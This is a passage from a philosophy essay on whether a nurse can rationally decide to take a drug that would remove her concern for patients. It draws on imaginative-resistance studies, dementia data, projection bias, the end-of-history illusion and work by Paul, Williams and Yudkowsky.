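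A sentence is then true or false relative to a pair (w, s), where w is a possible world and s is a sensibility, meaning a complete set of verdicts about what is cruel, beautiful and so on. (This is a more technical use of the word than Bailey's.) The words "in the story" change the world but leave the sensibility alone:

"In the story, P" is true at (w, s) if and only if P is true at (w′, s) for every world w′ that fits the story.

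The truth of "Holmes lived on Baker Street" does not depend on s. But to judge "Craig did the right thing", the reader applies her own s to worlds in which Craig shoots two people over a traffic jam, and he did wrong in all of them.

The nurse does much the same when she considers the drug. She imagines having taken it but keeps the sensibility she has now, which gives her the figure of 20. Franzén also describes an exception. A man watching his cat eat can say that the cat food is really tasty, and everyone understands that he means tasty to the cat. Similarly, the nurse can say that life on the drug would be good and mean that her later self would find it so. She can report the 90 accurately without sharing the sensibility behind it.

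Sensibilism is controversial, and many philosophers would insist that the shooting was wrong however anyone felt about it. The nurse doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the claim that matters to her is that people keep their own feelings when they imagine something. Elisabeth Camp gives a reason to doubt that they always do when she discusses how readily people respond to events in fiction differently from how they would in life. Franzén allows that a story can alter someone's feelings, but says that her feelings about the actual world then change too. That seems too strong, because a man can cheer for a gangster in a film and still call the police about a criminal neighbour the next day.

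### What the experiments found

In *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, Kim, Kneer and Stuart tested whether claims about value are harder to imagine than odd claims of fact. They recruited 1,216 people online and kept 845 after excluding those who failed an attention test or met other criteria set in advance. The study used six scenarios, three with a moral, comic or aesthetic claim and three with a factual one, and each came in four strengths. In one scenario, the only surviving work by Picasso's greatest student is a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Depending on the version, it is described as anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful works ever made.

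Each participant read one version and rated how weird the claim was, meaning how unusual, how surprising and how remote from our world. They then rated whether it would be true in a work of fiction, how difficult it was to imagine and whether it was possible to imagine. Weirdness explained 27 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and the type of claim, evaluative or factual, explained only another 1.9 per cent. Weirdness explained just 6.1 per cent of the variation in ratings of truth in the fiction, while the type of claim explained a further 13.2 per cent. People were reluctant to let an author decide what is beautiful or right, but they didn't find such claims much harder to imagine than equally weird factual claims.

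This is mildly encouraging for the nurse, since things usually seem less weird as they become familiar. But only one of the six scenarios was about morality, and participants always rated weirdness first, which may have influenced their answers about difficulty. They also had to imagine that the yellow canvas was beautiful, which is not quite the same as imagining being moved by it.

Other experiments suggest that willingness matters too. Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes developed a questionnaire, described in *Measuring the unimaginable* (2017), to measure how much imaginative resistance a person experiences. In a large sample, its items were consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.92 out of a possible 1. Black, in *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that people differ enormously, and that some say they can imagine anything while others don't want to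 think about it. Those who are easily disgusted or care a great deal about moral purity tend to resist more, as one would expect if they feared contagion. But after the researchers prompted people to think about disease, men resisted more and women less, which fear of contagion alone doesn't explain.

In two large studies, Black and her colleagues asked people separately how able and how willing they were to imagine various worlds. People said they were less willing than able to imagine morally deviant worlds. The gap was nearly as large for dystopias, such as an England with wolves roaming the towns, but for most other worlds the two answers were about the same. Perhaps people resist immoral worlds to protect their morals, and dystopias just because they are unpleasant to imagine. Much of this work was unpublished when Black described it, and people may not be good judges of what they could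 imagine if they tried. Still, these studies are the most direct evidence that the nurse's difficulty could be partly reluctance.

Some philosophers think the puzzle arises only because the stories are bad. Kathleen Stock argued that resistance fades once a claim has a suitable context. Her example was the claim that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. This becomes easier to accept if every girl in the town faces slavery. Black's group tested something close to this by asking people to describe a world in which the claim was true. Participants wrote more than they did for two nonmoral scenarios, but were still more likely to say afterwards that they had failed. However, Black spent hours looking for published fiction that openly declares an immoral act right and found one usable passage, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*, so novelists apparently seldom ask readers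 to accept such claims.

Context does make some difference. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, gave students a story styled as a Greek myth, in which Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a leaf that binds her to him forever and Zeus declares this just. Students who disapproved of the trick more strongly found it harder to imagine that it was all right (a correlation of 0.39 between approval and ease). Among the 33 students also asked about Greek mythology, those who knew it better found it easier to imagine this (a correlation of 0.54).

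In a second study, 30 people recruited online read two versions of a story in which a mother hands over her newborn daughter for sacrifice, one a police procedural set in Texas in 2010 and the other an Aztec myth. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the mother did the right thing averaged 3.03 for the Texan and 4.17 for the Aztec. Liao and colleagues say that readers tended to accept the sacrifice as right in the myth, but 4.17 is hard to distinguish from the midpoint of 4 because there were so few readers and their answers varied so much. The difference between the two stories is better supported, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2017 replication by Phelan.

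### Imagining people who don't mind

Liao and colleagues also asked whether the mother believed she had done right. The averages were 5.60 for Texas and 5.93 for the Aztec myth, with no significant difference. So readers who wouldn't accept that the sacrifice was right had little trouble accepting that someone thought it was. This limits what the nurse can learn from imaginative resistance. Its standard cases involve imagining that cruelty is right, whereas she has to imagine a woman who doesn't care that it is wrong. But people can attribute an attitude to someone without imagining how it feels to have it, as the historian of apartheid regularly does.

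Fiction with sympathetic villains is more helpful, because audiences seem to partly adopt the villain's point of view. Philosophers call such characters "rough heroes", after a phrase of Hume's. A rough hero has grave faults that are part of his character, he acts on them deliberately, and the story neither excuses him nor makes much of his remorse. Walter White in *Breaking Bad* and Hannibal Lecter are examples. Viewers often side with them without being told that making drugs or cannibalism is right.

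However, A. W. Eaton, who first set out the conditions for being a rough hero, thinks these characters are interesting because of the tension between condemning them and liking them. If so, viewers come to like the characters while still disapproving of them. Someone who hopes Lecter gets away still thinks he is a monster, whereas the nurse on the drug would have no such second thoughts.

Audiences also reject some of these characters for reasons that have little to do with how hard the characters are to imagine. Black stopped watching *Breaking Bad* after six episodes because she didn't want to engage with such realistic immorality, although she didn't think its makers were endorsing Walter White. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences find it harder to side with ruthless women, such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl*, than with ruthless men because the women also break the rules for how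 women should behave. The nurse might therefore find it easier to imagine a cold surgeon than a cold nurse, even if their coldness would feel the same.

Bradford Skow gives an example that comes closer to what the drug would do. In the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a fourteen-year-old runs away from New York to live in a hollow tree in the Catskills. After several months his father finds him, admires the arrangement and goes home the next day. When Skow first read the book, he didn't question any of this. He concludes that readers resist a story's moral outlook only if they both disagree with it and have occasion to ask whether it is correct. While he was following the story, he didn't mind that the boy was alone on a mountain, even though nobody had asked him to imagine that neglecting a child was acceptable.

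Skow's unconcern ended once he thought about the father's behaviour. While it lasted, it took no effort, unlike the nurse's attempts to hold back her concern, and it left him free to enjoy the book. A novelist could probably produce a similar unconcern in the nurse. In a chapter about a night shift, the man might groan in the middle of a sentence about who had eaten the last of the biscuits, and a reader who wanted to know would read on. The nurse would find it harder to write that chapter for herself, because she would have to decide where to put the groan.

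## How the consequences of losing a value can be predicted without imagining it

The nurse may never find a better picture of life on the drug than the ambulance passing under her window, but even a perfect picture would not tell her how long the man in the end bed would wait for his painkillers. To predict that, she has to know what her concern for strangers leads her to do on a night shift, and she can learn this without knowing how its absence feels. Similarly, a hospital engineer can predict what will happen on the ward if the call bells fail because he knows how the ward uses them.

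The case for predicting the consequences without imagining them is that a core value affects other people only through what its owner notices, decides and does, much of which they can see. The drug would remove one cause of the care the nurse's patients receive. To predict what would follow, she could work out what effects her concern has had, watch people who lack it, question people who have lost it, or look up how often such changes end badly.

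### What the concern was doing

Suppose the nurse gets out of her chair twenty times on a typical night. Fourteen times she is answering a bell or doing a scheduled round, which she would do anyway because the ward sister reads the log and the hospital pays her wages. The other six times she has heard or seen something that nobody would have blamed her for missing. Her concern plays a part in all twenty, but only those six depend on it. So she can predict that on the drug she would still answer the bells and do the rounds, but would miss most of the rest.

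This forecast could be wrong, because her other motives may depend on her concern. If she takes pride in her work only because she thinks the patients matter, the pride may fade a year after the concern does, and some of the fourteen will go with it. Her other motives have also never had to get her out of the chair by themselves. She can partly check whether they would, because the charts record what she did on nights when she was too tired to care. But tiredness slows people down in other ways too, so those nights may make the drug look worse than it is.

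Sharadin (2015) argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* that people can use similar reasoning even to predict whether they will like something they have never experienced. He says that what an experience is like for someone depends on what the person is like and on what the experience involves apart from how it feels. For example, Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have unusually many, unusually sensitive taste buds, are less likely to enjoy strong flavours. A supertaster who knows both facts can safely predict that she will dislike Vegemite, even though she can't know how it tastes before trying it. Sharadin calls the statistical facts that support such predictions "linking principles".

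Prospective parents can learn from linking principles only whether the experience will be good or bad. Sharadin thinks this is enough, given Paul's own argument. Paul accepts that they can foresee the expense and the lost sleep, but she argues that what it is like to have the child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. In that case, Sharadin replies, they need to know only which of the two it will be. This seems insufficient, because a linking principle can give them at most a probability, and to choose well they would also need some idea of how bad the bad case is. An 80 per cent chance of gaining 10, for example, does not make up for a 20 per cent chance of losing 50.

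The nurse has a further problem, because the drug changes what she is like. Sharadin admits that if an experience changes people, nobody can infer its effect on them directly from what they were like before, but he thinks the change itself is often predictable. Ordering catfish instead of trout transforms hardly anyone, but it might transform a man who has always kept the Jewish dietary laws, which forbid fish without scales, and his friends could predict that. A selfish man who adopts a puppy may become less selfish, but he is unlikely to become a saint. So a person can predict how she will change, and then predict how someone changed in that way would take to her new life. The nurse's doctor has already predicted how the drug will change her, but nobody has done this for parenthood or a religious conversion, and any mistake about the change carries over into the forecast of what follows.

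### The mystery box

The mystery box was originally a funfair closet in *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015). Jackson's Mary, still shut in her room, reads about the closet on a flyer. Entry is free, and all of its thousands of customers say they greatly valued the experience.

The example challenges Paul's inference from "she doesn't know what it is like" to "she can't judge what it is worth to her". Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to the taste of salt while her guard prefers salt, so how a thing tastes and how much someone values the taste are different facts. A person can also know the second without the first. People who have never spent a year in solitary confinement know they would hate it. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out making far more than decisions about children rationally. If Mary escaped and somebody asked her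 out, the date would have some small chance of eventually leading to parenthood, so by Paul's argument she would have no rational way to decide whether to go.

Mixed testimony still helps. If half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think her own chances of liking it are about even, and whether she tries it can depend on how she feels about risk.

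The closet is persuasive partly because we assume that its customers come out wanting the same things as before. If it instead gave everyone who entered a passion for closets, they would all still recommend it, but Mary would have much less reason to listen. The same goes for Dracula's minions, who in Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) think that becoming a vampire is an easy choice. Dougherty and colleagues aim their argument at experiences that teach people something new. They think any remaining difficulty in major life decisions comes from older, more familiar problems, and a change in core values raises one of those problems.

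The nurse can partly avoid it by choosing her questions. If she asks people on the drug whether they are glad they took it, she will hear the 90 again. But if she asks how many times they got up last night, their new values will affect the answer much less, and she can compare it with the charts. She should also talk to their patients, because people who no longer notice changes in a man's breathing can't report how often they miss one. She should check her own guesses about what she would come to want in the same way, since psychologists have found that people overestimate how closely their future preferences will resemble their present ones.

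### Whose statistics apply

Suppose a hospital has followed a hundred nurses who took the drug and finds that eighty of them still do their jobs well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moss thinks that people can know probabilities, not only plain facts. But as with childbirth and epidurals, the nurse can't simply take 80 per cent as her own chance, because she may belong to a group with a different rate.

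The hundred nurses might divide like this:

| How they worked before the drug | Number | Still good nurses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from routine | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Mostly from concern | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The nurse can estimate her chance even if she can't tell which group she belongs to. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either, her estimate should be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 = 57.5 per cent, and an estimate is enough to calculate an expected utility. Moss's point therefore only gives her reason to be less confident in her forecast, and perhaps not to say she "knows" it.

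She can still use it to decide what to find out next. Six of her twenty trips from the chair depended on her concern, so she probably works mostly from routine, though less completely than some. This is harder in real cases, because people may not have recorded the trait that divides the groups. A man considering a monastery can look up how many novices leave, but he may not learn until his second winter there that those who can't sing are the ones who leave.

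### A disease that removes concern

Nobody has run a trial of the nurse's drug, but frontotemporal dementia, which destroys nerve cells in the brain's frontal and temporal lobes, has a similar effect. People with its behavioural variant often lose their sympathy for others early on, while their memory is still fairly good.

Liljegren and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, reviewed the records of 2,397 patients at a clinic in San Francisco for criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness. They found it in 64 of the 171 patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia (37.4 per cent) and in 42 of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease (7.7 per cent). The offences included theft, trespassing, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances. The comparison is useful because Alzheimer's patients also lose mental abilities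 but usually keep their feeling for other people for longer. Mendez and colleagues found a similar difference in *Acquired Sociopathy and Frontotemporal Dementia* (2005). Of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 16 had behaved in ways they classed as sociopathic, compared with 2 of 28 with Alzheimer's.

These figures fit what anyone would predict from a loss of concern for others, but they don't isolate its effect, because the disease also damages self-control. The patients whom Mendez and colleagues interviewed knew that what they had done was wrong and said they had been unable to stop themselves. They claimed to feel remorse but did not act on it. The nurse on the drug would still be able to stop herself. She would have no new urge to steal, and if she left the man groaning, it would be so that she could drink her tea. The dementia also gets worse until patients lose language and the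 ability to plan, whereas her condition would stay the same.

Brain damage is an even poorer model for most ordinary changes of values. A recruit who comes to respect authority usually gains other commitments too and can say something about why, whereas a lesion doesn't supply any replacements. The clinical figures are a crude guide even to the loss of concern. A specialist clinic probably sees more than its share of difficult cases, and 107 of the 171 patients had no recorded offence. The nurse is worried about late painkillers, which would never appear in a list of crimes.

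Patients with the behavioural variant of the illness often don't notice that they have changed, so doctors ask their relatives. For the same reason, if she takes the drug, she should have somebody else keep the count.

### A mind that never gets bored

For some values there are no patients to observe. Everybody gets bored with something, so we can only predict what a mind without boredom would do by reasoning from what boredom does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, tries this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He describes a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over, and predicts that it would find one highly refined experience and replay it until the end of time.

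His reasoning depends on a trade-off between exploring, which means looking for something better, and exploiting, which means using the best thing found so far. Consider a diner who cares only about how good each dinner is and doesn't mind repetition. Her favourite dish is worth 8, and any dish she hasn't tried is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. A new dish is worth 7 on average, so by trying one she gives up a point on average tonight. But if it turns out to be worth 10, she gains two points at every later dinner, so with a thousand dinners ahead of her, she should experiment. Once she finds a dish worth 10, no other dish can be better, and she should order it every night from then on.

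In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky suggests that evolution gave people boredom to make them explore, but that they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. A mind that wanted novelty only as a means would explore only while doing so helped it achieve its other goals. For example, a machine whose single goal was to make paperclips would put a lot of effort into searching for better methods early on. As the search turned up less and less, it would spend less time thinking and make more paperclips, always using the best method it knew.

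A mind without boredom would still have a reason to keep learning as long as learning served its goal, and that reason could substitute for boredom while there was something useful left to learn. If the restaurant changed its menu every week, for example, the diner would keep trying new dishes for as long as she ate there. So the prediction assumes a world that eventually runs out of useful surprises, and a mind with a fixed goal and the power to arrange everything around it. A person who stopped minding repetition would have much less power than that, because she would still have a job and friends who wanted to eat at different restaurants.

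Some readers of the essay on boredom also doubted that people care about novelty as much as it suggests. One observed that many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Another contrasted players who can enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. If these readers are right, a person could lose much of her boredom with little effect, as long as she kept her other values.

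Yudkowsky also judges the outcome he predicts, saying that a universe filled with one repeated experience would be dull and contain almost nothing of worth. The mind repeating the experience wouldn't find it dull, because it has lost the capacity for boredom. He accepts this and doesn't claim that the mind has made a mistake. In his view, any standard for ranking futures has to be held by somebody, and he is using the one humans hold. He also sees that others could judge our lives dull in the same way. In the essay on boredom, he suggests that aliens who were more easily bored than humans might look at one day in one person's life and not bother with the rest.

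Someone can therefore accept the prediction without agreeing that the outcome would be bad. One reader more or less did, and saw no reason not to dissolve into permanent pleasure once everyone had dealt with suffering elsewhere. More facts about exploration and exploitation would not settle that disagreement.

### The woman who had been 42 for three hundred years

Bernard Williams wrote about the boredom of Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play that Janáček turned into an opera. She has been 42 for three hundred years, and everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. Mitchell-Yellin explains the theory behind the story in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*. Some desires, such as the desire for a good meal or a roof over one's head, are conditional on being alive anyway. Others, which Williams calls categorical, give a person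 a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a book or to be a loving partner can be a desire of this kind. Elina's boredom consists in the loss of her categorical desires.

Williams predicts that the same would eventually happen to anyone. Given enough time, a person's categorical desires would fade or different ones would replace them. Several philosophers dispute this. John Martin Fischer has argued that some desires are for things that one can enjoy again and again, or can never fully obtain. Others think it depends on the person. These objections concern a prediction, so observing a few people who lived for a thousand years could in principle settle the matter.

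His conclusion that an immortal life would be meaningless depends on more than the forecast. He also requires that the person living in the far future be the same person who is deciding now, and that her life offer some hope of satisfying the categorical desires she has now. A woman who replaced all her desires every century and enjoyed herself throughout would fail this test, because her later pleasures would offer nothing to the woman who was choosing. Critics reply that ordinary people change a great deal between twenty and seventy without anyone concluding that they no longer exist. Mitchell-Yellin keeps the test but replaces desires with values. He then finds a different threat to the immortal, that the world will stop offering the things she thinks worthwhile. For example, someone who lives for opera might outlive every opera house without ever getting bored with opera.

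Boredom is essential to both Williams's and Yudkowsky's verdicts, but Williams's Elina has too much of it, while the mind Yudkowsky describes can't feel it. If a pill abolished Elina's boredom, her complaint would end, and Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests that she would pick the best way she had ever found to spend an evening and repeat it. Elina in her first century might have looked at those identical evenings and thought that something had gone badly wrong, while the later Elina would have no objection. Some philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, would give weight to the values of both. But the two could agree about what happens each evening, even if they judge it differently.

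### Whether people decide by how it would feel

A forecast like this helps the nurse only if it covers something she wants to base her decision on. Paul assumes that the main consideration in a transformative decision is usually what the outcome will be like to live through, which is the one thing outside evidence can't convey. Reuter and Messerli (2018) tested this assumption in *Transformative Decisions*. They accepted that nobody can know beforehand how parenthood feels, and asked how much that ignorance matters.

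They begin with some arithmetic. Suppose that Mary is thinking of having a child and gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, the cost 0.35 and how it would feel 0.25. Each option then gets a score from 0 to 1 on each consideration. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one scores 1 there and not having one scores 0. The cost is bearable, so both options score 0.5. Leaving feelings out, the totals are:

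Having a child: 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575

Not having a child: 0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175

If parenthood turned out to feel dreadful, not having a child would gain at most 0.25 and reach 0.425, still below the 0.575 for having a child. Mary can therefore rank the options without knowing how parenthood feels. She can do this whenever the gap between the two totals is at least as large as the weight she gives to feelings. If that weight is above 0.5, the gap cannot be large enough, even if all her other considerations favor the same option.

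To find out what weights people use, Reuter and Messerli asked participants online how they would decide whether to have a child. The participants rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Among the 53 who were not parents, discussing it with a partner averaged 8.66, the cost 8.26, consistency with their other goals 7.85 and imagining how it would feel 7.68. Openness to becoming a different person and reading about the pros and cons came last. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into weights, imagining how it would feel received 17 per cent on average. They hadn't asked whether each consideration favoured having a child or not, so they tested every possible combination. How it would feel changed the outcome in only 35 per cent of them. It mattered somewhat more in other decisions, ranking second when people considered becoming vampires and first, though not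 significantly so, when they chose between an unknown planet and life on Earth under alien rule.

The 17 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because anyone who rates all six considerations equally gives each about 16.7 per cent, and even the highest, the partner's wishes, reached only 20. A participant who rated feelings 10 could give them at least half the weight only by rating the other five at an average of 2 or less. The scores also run only from 0 to 1, so they can hardly reflect Paul's thought that parenthood might turn out far better or worse than anyone had allowed for. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, points to the conflict between that thought and the view that known considerations are often enough. The survey doesn't resolve this conflict, because people can't report how much an experience will surprise them before they have it.

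Paul and the psychologists Chituc and Crockett raised a different objection in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (2021). They argue that the participants showed an evaluability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is easier to assess. Somebody who knows nothing about diamonds will choose by size because he can't judge clarity, although he would care about clarity if he could see it. Similarly, people choosing between an interesting job at $60,000 and a tedious one at $70,000 tend to overestimate how much happier the extra $10,000 would make them, because salaries are easier to compare than boredom. So people may give little weight to how parenthood would feel only because they know they can't assess it.

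They repeated the survey with 100 childless people aged between 18 and 40 and got the same ranking, with how it would feel in fourth place again. Then they asked participants to imagine that they could spend 24 hours in a possible future with their own child and return with vivid memories, without any time having passed. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay for it. People who wanted children but weren't certain were the most willing to go, at 96 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of those who were very certain they didn't want any. This pattern suggests that participants wanted help with a decision, not just the novelty of time travel. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) later reported further results supporting the same explanation.

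This is a good explanation of the low ratings, but it doesn't restore Paul's stronger claim. People can want to know something and still treat it as one consideration among six. The median payment was $150, which is a small sum for information that is supposed to settle whether to have a child. The mean was much higher, at $137,450, because a few people named enormous sums, up to $10 million. A day in the future would also show people more than how being a parent felt, such as whether their partner got up in the night.

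### What Paul thinks outside evidence leaves out

Paul can accept that outside evidence often predicts well, but she objects to what choosing by it does to the chooser. She describes Sally, who has long believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled, and who then learns of surveys suggesting that most people's well-being falls after they have one. If Sally decides against having a child, she puts strangers' answers ahead of something she has wanted for years, without knowing whether she resembles them. If she goes ahead anyway, she seems to be ignoring the best evidence there is. Paul thinks people want such choices to be authentic, meaning that they express the chooser's own deepest commitments, and that someone who defers to the statistics loses this.

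One good reply is that, on many versions of decision theory, Sally's preferences only have to be consistent with one another. A woman can consistently want a child more than she wants to be happy, so the surveys don't require her to stop wanting one. Another good reply is that Sally may not have had an authentic preference to lose. Paul holds that an authentic preference must rest on having grasped in imagination what one is choosing, and by Paul's own account Sally couldn't do that with parenthood before or after she read the surveys.

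How far the complaint applies to the nurse depends on which statistics she uses. If she refuses the drug because six times a night somebody would go without help, the number comes from outside, but it matters to her only because she cares about her patients. But if she took the drug because 95 per cent of the people on it were glad, she would be substituting their gladness for her own judgement, which is much closer to what Paul objects to.

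Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it. This might suit someone deciding about parenthood or vampirism. For the nurse, it would mean letting the man in the end bed wait so that she could find out what it was like not to hear him. Still, Paul is right that hospital records would leave something out. With good enough figures, the nurse could know how often she would get up if she took the drug, how long her patients would wait and how well she would sleep, and still have no idea what she would be thinking while she filled in the charts.

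## How present preferences distort predictions about future selves

If no hospital has kept such figures, the nurse will have to forecast her life on the drug herself, and she will probably underestimate how much her preferences will change. People tend to make this mistake, which economists call projection bias. For example, a man who shops for the week while hungry buys too much because he chooses as though he will be that hungry until Saturday.

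Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express the bias as a formula. They write u(c, s) for the utility a person gets from c when she is in state s, where a state is whatever determines her tastes at the time, such as hunger, habit or mood. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict how much she will like c in state s arrives at:

Predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

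Here α is a number from 0 to 1. If it is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she assumes that her tastes won't change. In between, she gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size. Loewenstein and his co-authors found this pattern in almost all the evidence they reviewed.

For the nurse, c is life on the drug. She rates it 20 now and would rate it 90 once she had changed. If α is 0.4, she predicts that her changed self will rate it 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62. This prediction mixes her present and later ratings, much as she combined her later self's behaviour with her present self's feelings when she first pictured herself on the drug and imagined staying at the desk and feeling ashamed.

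Refusing the drug would leave her values as they are, so the bias doesn't affect that forecast, which stays at 80. Someone who cared only about how satisfied she would be later should take the drug, because 90 is more than 80. With the bias, she would refuse it, because she would predict 62 instead of 90. Any α above one-seventh (about 0.14) would reverse her choice. The nurse, however, bases her choice on what would happen to her patients, which is why she gives the drug 20. She could correct the 62 to 90 without changing her mind.

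The bias can also make a change look better than it will be. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to stop when he graduates. By then he wants cigarettes more than he expected, so he keeps smoking.

Their analysis of durable goods raises a further problem for permanent choices. Someone whose desire for a thing varies from day to day will overvalue it on the days she wants it most. If she has many chances to buy it and can't easily get rid of it afterwards, she is likely to buy it on one of those days, so on average people buy too many such things. If the doctor left his offer open for a year, the nurse would have to refuse it after every shift, including the worst one, because accepting once would be permanent.

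### Snacks, winter clothes and coffee mugs

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The participants chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. They also made the choice at one of those two times, which gave four groups of 50. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. These are the percentages who chose something unhealthy:

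| When choosing | For a time when they would be hungry | For a time when they would have eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 44% |
| Had just eaten | 56% | 26% |

(The 44 comes from the number of people in that group, though Loewenstein and colleagues give it as 42.)

People took their future hunger into account. Expecting to be hungry raised the proportion of unhealthy choices by about 32 percentage points. But being hungry when they chose also raised it by about 20 points, although their current hunger did not predict how hungry they would be in a week.

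The table also gives a rough estimate of α. Among people who chose in the same state in which they would eat, 78 per cent chose a chocolate bar when hungry and 26 per cent after lunch, a difference of 52 points. People who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon fell 22 points short of the 78 per cent, or 42 per cent of the difference. Hungry people choosing for after lunch were 18 points above the 26 per cent, or 35 per cent of the difference. An α of 0.4 is therefore plausible, although the proportion of people who choose a chocolate bar is not strictly a utility.

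A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, 62 to 82 per cent of those who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. This happened even among people who had been just as hungry when they first chose, so they can't have been ignorant of how hunger would feel. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that they had been trying to make their later selves eat better. Ulysses likewise had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A person who chooses against her later preferences may therefore have predicted them correctly.

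The same bias appears when people spend their own money. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather items and estimated that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. The effect is small, but it appeared even though these customers had lived through many winters and presumably knew that a cold day doesn't last.

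Hunger and cold are temporary states, but an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler tested whether people could predict their attachment to something new. The researchers showed participants a coffee mug and asked them to imagine owning it and say how much money they would want for it. When the participants later received real mugs and answered again, they wanted significantly more. They had failed to predict how attached they would become to a mug within a single session, which is a reason to doubt a prospective parent's predictions about their future self.

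### The end-of-history illusion

None of these experiments involved anything a person would call a value. The best-known evidence about values comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The researchers asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They then compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as what 30-year-olds predicted and what 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers concluded that people of all ages think they have only recently become the person they will always be.

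The study of values recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a French television programme. Participants rated how important ten values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them now, and either how important they had been ten years earlier or how important they would be ten years later. The gap between predicted and remembered change was larger here (a standardised coefficient of 0.46) than in similar studies of personality (0.14) and of favourite things such as food and music (0.19). It shrank with age but remained among people over 50.

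In a smaller study, 170 people said how much they would pay for a concert. Those asked about seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time would pay $129 on average, while those asked about seeing their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week would pay only $80. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that this comparison is unfair, because someone whose old favourite band used to be good may have heard its later albums or already seen it several times.

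Jarrett's main objection is that the researchers relied on memory. If the 40-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed, the 30-year-olds may have predicted correctly. For personality, Quoidbach and his co-authors had a partial answer. They used an American survey in which the same people had described their personalities twice, about ten years apart, and found that the two sets of answers agreed at 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. In their own sample, present personality agreed with remembered personality at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65, so people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers made no such check for values.

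Another objection is that a person can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose a man thinks that security is equally likely to matter two points more or two points less to him in ten years. His best single guess is that it will matter as much as it does now, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero, although he is certain that he will change by two points. Berreby, a science writer, reports a similar argument by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg about favourite things. If each of a woman's five favourites independently has a 30 per cent chance of changing, she should predict that each one will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

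Quoidbach and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what way, and still found the gap. Berreby considers this the only fair comparison in the paper. But it isn't evidence about values, since the participants could have been thinking about other changes, such as in their weight.

Later researchers followed the same people over time, which is a better test. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three waves of the American survey. Of 2,390 adults, 37.7 per cent correctly predicted how much their life satisfaction would change over roughly the next decade, while 26.4 per cent expected too much change and 35.9 per cent too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people don't have the illusion.

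Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that average satisfaction can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. When they counted only the size of each person's change and ignored its direction, they found that people had predicted too little change. The difference was small, with a coefficient of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 10. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the dispute depended on whether one counts the direction of a change or only its size. Both analyses can be right, but they concern satisfaction with life, which is not a value.

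Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 students before and after graduation, four months apart. Participants rated ten values and their personality traits, predicted their later answers, and afterwards tried to remember their earlier ones. Averaged over all the measures, they predicted much less change than occurred (a difference of 0.72 standard deviations) and also remembered less than occurred (0.51). So memory does not seem to have exaggerated past change, contrary to Jarrett's concern.

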